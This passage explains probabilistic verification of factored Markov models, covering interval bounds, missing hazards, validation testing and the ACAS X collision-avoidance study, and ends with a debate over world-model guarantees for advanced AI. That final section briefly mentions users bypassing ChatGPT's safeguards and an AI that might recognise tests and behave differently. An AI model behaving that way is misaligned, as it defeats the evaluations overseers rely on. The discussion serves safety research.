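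Mathiesen and colleagues construct an interval for each feature in this way. They count a cell as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the goal, and as unsafe if it touches the unsafe region or lies outside the grid. The resulting bounds hold for the original continuous system if the random disturbances to different features are independent or form a mixture of the kind described above.

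An alternative to probability intervals is to keep single probabilities and calculate a separate bound on the error. Mathiesen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a car-parking problem with 100 steps. Intervals on a grid of 2,500 cells gave an average error of 0.020 and took 36 MB. Single probabilities needed 90,000 cells to reduce the error to 0.029, but took 29 MB. So neither approach had a clear advantage in memory on this two-dimensional problem, although the number of cells matters more as dimensions are added.

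Probability intervals for individual cells can also allow distributions that the system cannot have. In an example from *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), the intervals allow two neighbouring cells to both have probability 0, although the system moves into one or the other with probability at least 1/5. Adding a lower bound on their combined probability excludes this case. Bounding more groups of cells gives tighter results but takes longer to process, and there is no clear method for choosing the groups.

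When the dynamics are unknown, Nazeri and colleagues construct the intervals from recorded transitions. They require a *Lipschitz constant* for each feature, which limits how quickly the outcome can change as the starting point changes. They use this constant to widen each recorded outcome to a range that covers the outcomes from every starting point in the same cell. Ranges that lie entirely within a target interval count towards the lower bound on its probability, and any range that touches it counts towards the upper bound.

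For the robot on a plane, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal rose from 0.50 with 1,000 samples per cell and action to 0.87 with 25,000. Taking 25,000 samples per cell and action requires about 182 billion transitions in total, far more than anyone could collect from a physical robot.

Models learned this way have a further weakness when there is no step limit. A finite number of samples can never rule out a transition, so every cell has a small positive upper bound on the probability of moving directly to an unsafe state. In the worst case, the probability equals this bound at every step, and the process eventually becomes unsafe with probability 1. Nazeri and colleagues prove that the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is therefore 0, however much data there is. A step limit avoids this problem, and independent knowledge of how large the disturbances can get can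 also avoid it.

### Environments that change

A factored model has a fixed list of features, but the number of pedestrians on a street changes. Volk and colleagues warn that unbounded counters and lists can make the state space infinite, in which case the program that builds the model may never finish. The modeller can instead provide a fixed number of slots, each empty or holding one pedestrian's position. On a grid with 100 positions, five slots have $101^5$, or about 10 billion, combinations. If the pedestrians are interchangeable, merging equivalent states reduces this to about 97 million. Treating the arrival of a sixth pedestrian as unsafe keeps the computed risk from being too low, whereas ignoring that pedestrian could make it too low.

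The tables also stay the same at every step. If the dynamics change on a known schedule, such as the seasons, adding a clock feature is enough. If the plant is either damp or dry throughout a run and nobody knows which, the model needs a hidden feature with two values. Without it, the model misses another common cause of failure. Suppose the two conditions are equally likely, and each machine fails with probability 0.15 when the plant is damp and 0.05 when it is dry. Each machine's average failure probability is still 0.1, but the probability that both fail together is 0.0125, not the 0.01 that follows from treating the failures as independent.

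Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target as closely as desired in some cases, including when a hidden condition never changes. Their algorithm takes triply exponential time, so the result is theoretical for now. For gradual, unpredictable drift, a modeller can use the uncertainty sets described earlier. Suilen and colleagues distinguish *static* uncertainty, where the probabilities stay fixed, from *dynamic* uncertainty, where they can change at every step. The dynamic version covers any drift that stays within the sets.

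Other agents may change their behaviour in response to the policy. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors each night, and a burglar has tried each door half the time according to past records. In an MDP with these probabilities, the policy "always watch door 1" has a risk of 0.5 per night. But a burglar who notices the pattern will try door 2 and succeed every time.

To cover a burglar who learns, without modelling the learning, the modeller can leave the burglar's choice open and compute the worst case for the guard's fixed policy. Finding the best policy for the guard requires a *stochastic game*, in which the two players have opposing aims. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that researchers have used such games to analyse attacks on computer systems. A worst-case analysis may be too pessimistic about people who mean no harm. It also covers only the actions in the model, so the guarantee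 does not apply if the burglar can climb through a window and the model has only doors.

### Where the factored form fits well

Engineered systems often avoid these difficulties. Hardware consists of separate modules, and each module affects only the few others connected to it. Communication protocols have written rules, and many use random choices whose probabilities are known exactly because the designers set them. Engineers often have a list of the ways each component can fail, and each failure mode can become a feature value.

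Researchers have used probabilistic model checking to study *NAND multiplexing*, a design for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts by running many copies of a logic gate in parallel. Such designs matter in nanotechnology, where manufacturing defects make individual parts unreliable. The researchers modelled the circuit as a Markov chain and computed how small changes in component reliability affected the whole circuit. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that this work exposed a flaw in an earlier analysis of the design.

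Biological systems are harder to describe with a factored model because their mechanisms are often poorly understood. Their features may also change together, as in the sepsis model, which had to list transitions between whole clusters of patients.

### Hazards without a feature

Boutilier and colleagues call the choice of features an important part of designing the problem. That choice depends on the question being studied. For example, Volk and colleagues leave the number of players out of their board-game model because the players win or lose together. They would need to add the number of players to find out which player picks the most fruit.

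For safety, the most serious modeling mistake is to leave out the harm itself. The plant model has features for the two machines but none for the mechanic who services them. No formula can limit the mechanic's risk of injury, because no label in the model refers to it. The model's safest policy services a machine at every step, which may be the most dangerous policy for the mechanic. Exact arithmetic and certificates don't help, because they concern only the states in the model. The program that removes irrelevant features doesn't help either, because it can't identify missing ones.

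If the modeller leaves out a cause of failure, such as power cuts, a verifier can still compute the probability that both machines fail, but the answer is wrong.

A modeller can allow for unlisted hazards by adding a small probability $\varepsilon$ of moving directly to an unsafe state at every step. This added risk quickly dominates the result. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the risk over 200 steps is at least 0.18, even if the rest of the model is perfectly safe. The modeller has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from incident records or other evidence about the real environment, because it cannot be derived from the model.

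## Testing whether the model matches the environment

A verified probability applies to a real system only as far as the model resembles that system. Hidden common causes, missing parents and gradual drift all show up in data, some within a hundred steps and others only after millions. Engineers can look for them before and after the system goes into use.

### Checking single steps

The most direct test compares the feature tables with new records of the system. The tester sorts the recorded steps by table row and compares each observed frequency with the probability in the table. In the plant, a running machine beside a working neighbour should fail in about a tenth of its steps. This test detects wrong entries, and it can also detect a missing parent if the tester splits the steps in a row by another feature and the frequencies differ.

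Errors in the probabilities of rare events take far more data to detect. If the table gives a failure probability of 0.1 and the true value is 0.12, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 1,500 observations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two values are 0.001 and 0.0012, it needs about 165,000. A row for a situation that never occurs in the records remains untested, however long the records are.

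### Checking independence

The product formula can be wrong even when every table is right. To test the formula, the tester takes steps with the same action and parent values, and counts how often the features change together.

In the plant with power cuts, both machines' tables pass the first test, but the machines fail together in 5.3% of the idle steps that start with both up, instead of 1%. A tester who raises the alarm at four or more joint failures in 100 steps has a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 78% chance of detecting the power cuts.

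With 20 machines there are 190 pairs to test, and a 5% false-alarm rate for each would produce nine or ten false alarms. A stricter threshold avoids them but requires more data. Tests on pairs also miss any dependence that appears only when three or more features are considered together.

### Counting failures in whole runs

The tester can also compare the verified probability with the real system's failure rate. This test can reveal any kind of error in the model, including the omission of features that nobody thought to record, but it doesn't show where the error is.

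If runs fail independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

About $3/p$ failure-free runs are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below $p$. The plant's limit of 0.05 requires 59 runs, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. Even a safe system may miss this target, since an operator with a true two-step risk of 0.0104 gets through 59 runs without a failure only 54% of the time. If one failure occurs, the required number of runs rises to about $4.7/p$.

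Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without an intervention, and 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take three million miles without one. They add that their conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same, and that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

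A model can reduce the number of trials needed, because it computes the probability of a rare combination from those of more common events. Suppose 3,000 failure-free trials of each of two backup systems put both failure probabilities below 0.001. If the systems fail independently, both fail together less than once in a million trials, which would take three million trials to show directly. However, if a common cause disables both systems with probability 0.00001, they fail together at least ten times as often as that limit, and 3,000 joint trials would have only a 3% chance of revealing it.

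Milder events provide evidence sooner, but they can mislead. For the idle plant, the original model puts the probability that at least one machine is down after two steps at 0.34. With the power cuts, the true probability is 0.27, because more of the failures coincide. A tester who looked only at this event would think the model too pessimistic, although it greatly understates the risk of losing both machines.

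### Monitoring during use

A monitor compares each new observation with the model's predictions while the system is running. A single observation is enough to show that the model is wrong if the model gives it probability 0, as when a broken machine starts working without being serviced in a model that makes this impossible.

A changed probability takes longer to detect. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm once the observations are 100 times as likely under a doubled failure rate as under the original one. It then detects a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 after about 100 steps on average, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 after about 12,000. In both cases, more than 20 failures have happened by then. A monitor should therefore watch frequent minor events, such as failures of single machines, because waiting for 20 collisions would be unacceptable.

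The policy may also move into untested parts of the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. As part of a research agenda rather than a finished system, Delgrange proposes that the verifier keep an error estimate for each part of the model and treat such routes as uncertified until the robot has more data. Existing estimates often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or cover every state, which stops being true when the policy changes.

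### Verifying again when parameters drift

When a parameter changes, the verifier has to recompute the risk. For small models, *parametric model checking* can do most of this work in advance by computing a formula instead of a number. Let $q$ be the probability that an unserviced machine fails beside a working neighbour. For the operator who services whichever machine is down, and machine 1 when both are up, the two-step risk is

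$$0.00075 + 0.09675\,q.$$

At $q = 0.1$ this gives 0.0104, as before. If the limit were 0.012, the operator would exceed it once $q$ rose above 0.116, so the formula also shows how accurately the engineers need to know $q$.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a project with mobile robots in offices and care homes, whose control software reruns probabilistic model checking as the map of the building changes.

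*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman et al., 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework for systems that need several models of different types. A *dependency parameter* of one model is a probability or expected value that the tool computes from another model. An *external parameter* comes from outside the models. The user can enter a fixed value for it, or the tool can estimate it from logs or live measurements, either by taking a simple average or by combining the data with a prior estimate.

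The main example is a robot that helps a person put on a coat. One model describes picking up the coat, a second describes the camera system that judges whether the person is comfortable, a third decides how to use that system, and a fourth covers the dressing itself. The program first estimates the external parameters and solves the models that others depend on. For models that depend on each other, such as the second and third, it sets up equations and solves them together. It then checks the property the user asked about.

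The first three pick-up times in the example are 47, 92 and 61 seconds. Their mean gives a rate of 0.015 per second, so an attempt would finish within 90 seconds with probability 0.74. If the times follow the exponential distribution that the model assumes, a 95% confidence interval for this probability, based on these three observations alone, runs from 0.24 to 0.96. A verifier who used only the average would miss this uncertainty. A prior estimate can make the combined estimate slow to reflect drift. If the prior counts as much as 1,000 steps with a failure rate of 0.1, and the machine then fails in 20 of 100 new steps, the combined estimate rises only to 0.109.

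Calinescu and colleagues tested the tool on five systems, including a fleet of robots and a motion sensor linked to smart lighting. Checking a property took between 0.03 and 3.1 seconds on a laptop, which is fast enough to repeat during many kinds of use. In four of the five systems, the external parameters they list have fixed values, such as a probability of 0.05 that a grid cell contains an obstacle. The experiments show that the tool can combine the models quickly, but they don't measure how accurately it estimates parameters or how soon it notices a change.

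### A collision-avoidance system for aircraft

ACAS X is a system that warns pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lincoln Laboratory developed it as a successor to TCAS, which follows fixed rules and works poorly when pilots react unexpectedly. Such reactions contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. ACAS X instead looks up its advice in a table computed from an MDP. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) verified an early version of ACAS X.

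The model covers the last 40 seconds before the two aircraft are at the same horizontal position, in steps of one second. If their heights then differ by no more than 100 feet, the event counts as a near mid-air collision. The model has five features besides the time left:

| Feature | Values in the original model |
|---|---|
| Height difference | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 |
| Climb rate of the equipped aircraft | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 |
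| Climb rate of the other aircraft | the same |
| Last advisory | "clear of conflict", or one of six orders to climb or descend |
| Pilot's response | following the advisory, or flying freely |

The last two features have 13 possible combinations, so there are 40 × 21³ × 13 = 4,815,720 states. Each second, a pilot who has not yet responded starts to follow an ordinary advisory with probability 1/6, or an urgent one with probability 1/5. Until the pilot responds, the aircraft's climb rate changes at random. The other aircraft's climb rate also changes at random, throughout the encounter.

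Two approximations make this continuous system finite. The first replaces the normally distributed random accelerations with five outcomes. With probability 1/3 neither aircraft accelerates, and otherwise exactly one of them accelerates up or down by a fixed amount. This preserves the mean and variance, but the accelerations are no longer independent, since the two aircraft never accelerate at random in the same second. The second approximation divides the probability of each resulting state among the nearest grid points. For example, a height difference of 130 feet becomes 100 feet with probability 0.7 and 200 feet with probability 0.3.

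PRISM could not express this second approximation. It loaded a simplified model as a decision diagram, but the researchers gave up on its hybrid engine after waiting ten minutes. They wrote their own program, which computes transitions as needed and stores values for only one time step at a time.

The highest probability of a near collision from any starting state was 0.000692. If the pilot always reacted at once, this probability fell to 0.000000023, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the risk in the model therefore comes from the pilot reacting late or not at all. In one of the remaining near collisions, the other aircraft climbs and then descends at exactly the wrong moments.

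The researchers also checked for situations where the system gives no warning although the probability of a near collision is above 10%. This happens when the aircraft are at nearly the same height with about 12 seconds left, but the probability of getting into such a situation was at most 0.3%. A third property concerned alerts that switch off and then on again. The researchers suspect that the penalties used to compute the table encourage this, because switching an alert off briefly can avoid the penalty for reversing an order.

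They then varied the grid. The table shows near collisions per 10,000 encounters under the original advisory table and under one computed on a finer grid, for starting conditions that make a collision likely.

| How the researchers evaluated it | Original table | Finer table |
|---|---|---|
| Model with twice the original resolution | 4.85 | 4.19 |
| Model with 5 times the resolution for climb rates and 10 times for height | 2.90 | 2.31 |
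| Simulation of the continuous equations | 2.48–2.58 | 2.06–2.16 |

The coarser of the two models overstated the original table's risk by nearly a factor of two, and the finer one overstated it by about 15%. One likely reason is that dividing heights among grid points adds random movement that the aircraft don't have. These errors were on the safe side, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou warn that errors won't necessarily be. The finer table beat the original on every measure in the first model but caused slightly more alerts in the second, so a comparison between two policies can depend on the grid.

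A finer grid doesn't always produce a safer policy. When the researchers recomputed the advisory table on finer grids with the original costs, near collisions became more frequent, because the new tables achieved a better total score by giving fewer alerts.

The simulation took 38,796,000 samples to narrow the estimate for the original table to the range above. The simulation tests the discretisation but not the equations, because it uses the same assumptions about pilots and aircraft. Only real encounters can test the equations, and showing that the rate is below 2.5 in 10,000 would take about 12,000 encounters without a near collision. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses for severely restricting how the other aircraft may manoeuvre. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, in *Modelling and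 Simulation of Intrinsic Uncertainties in Validation of Collision Avoidance Systems*, find that existing validation methods account only to a limited extent for sensor noise and differences between pilots.

### Can models of the world guarantee that AI is safe?

An encounter between two aircraft is a narrow problem with well-understood physics. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for advanced AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts: a *world model* that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the model. They suggest PCTL as one possible language for the specification.

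They begin with the weakness of testing. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently. They say that any argument for safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so people can inspect them.

They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The model has to predict only what matters to the specification, and it can leave human behaviour open instead of predicting it. The guarantee can also allow for possible errors in the model. If the model fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model does so in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Finally, an AI that could reliably carry out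 complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, answers that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend that effort studying specific threats. The talk's main example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences that have been proven harmless. That would require predicting what an arbitrary sequence does in the human body, which is far beyond current biology. Other critics point out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the detailed state of human cells.

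The critics are right that a proof doesn't remove the need for validation, which can require a lot of data. By the formula with $\varepsilon$, keeping the loss below 0.001 over 200 steps requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.000005. By the $3/p$ rule, confirming this from observation alone takes about 600,000 steps without a model error, all under the conditions in which the AI will operate.

The argument from dangerous AI is also weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the outcome of only one plan, whereas a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. Leaving human behaviour open avoids having to predict it, but the resulting worst case may be so pessimistic that no useful policy passes. But the objection about biology doesn't apply to every use of AI. The ACAS X study shows that, for a controller in a well-understood machine, a model can reveal specific weaknesses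 even when the model's absolute probabilities are uncertain.

### What has happened since

Dalrymple launched a £59 million programme based on these ideas at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has since dropped a planned second round of such projects and now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

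*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, gives two reasons for the wider change of course. AI advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building general verification tools. International agreement to release powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had also become less likely.

The change doesn't confirm the critics' view, because neither reason for it is that world models proved impossible to build. But the programme will produce less evidence on the disputed point as a result. The rules of a programming language are written down, unlike those of a hospital or a city. Some work on physical systems continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now testing applications with companies.

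The revised plan also addresses two of the problems described above, through tools that check observations against the model during use and research on how an outsider can be sure that a proof refers to the system actually running.

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, is taking a different approach at the nonprofit LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes an AI that estimates how likely events are but has no goals of its own. As LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains, training rewards the system for how well its hypotheses explain the data, never for the consequences of its answers. A separate safeguard withholds answers it rates as too risky. The mathematical argument is that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. This argument addresses the predictor's honesty,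 but an honest predictor can still be wrong about rare events, so its probabilities need to be compared with real outcomes, like any other model's.
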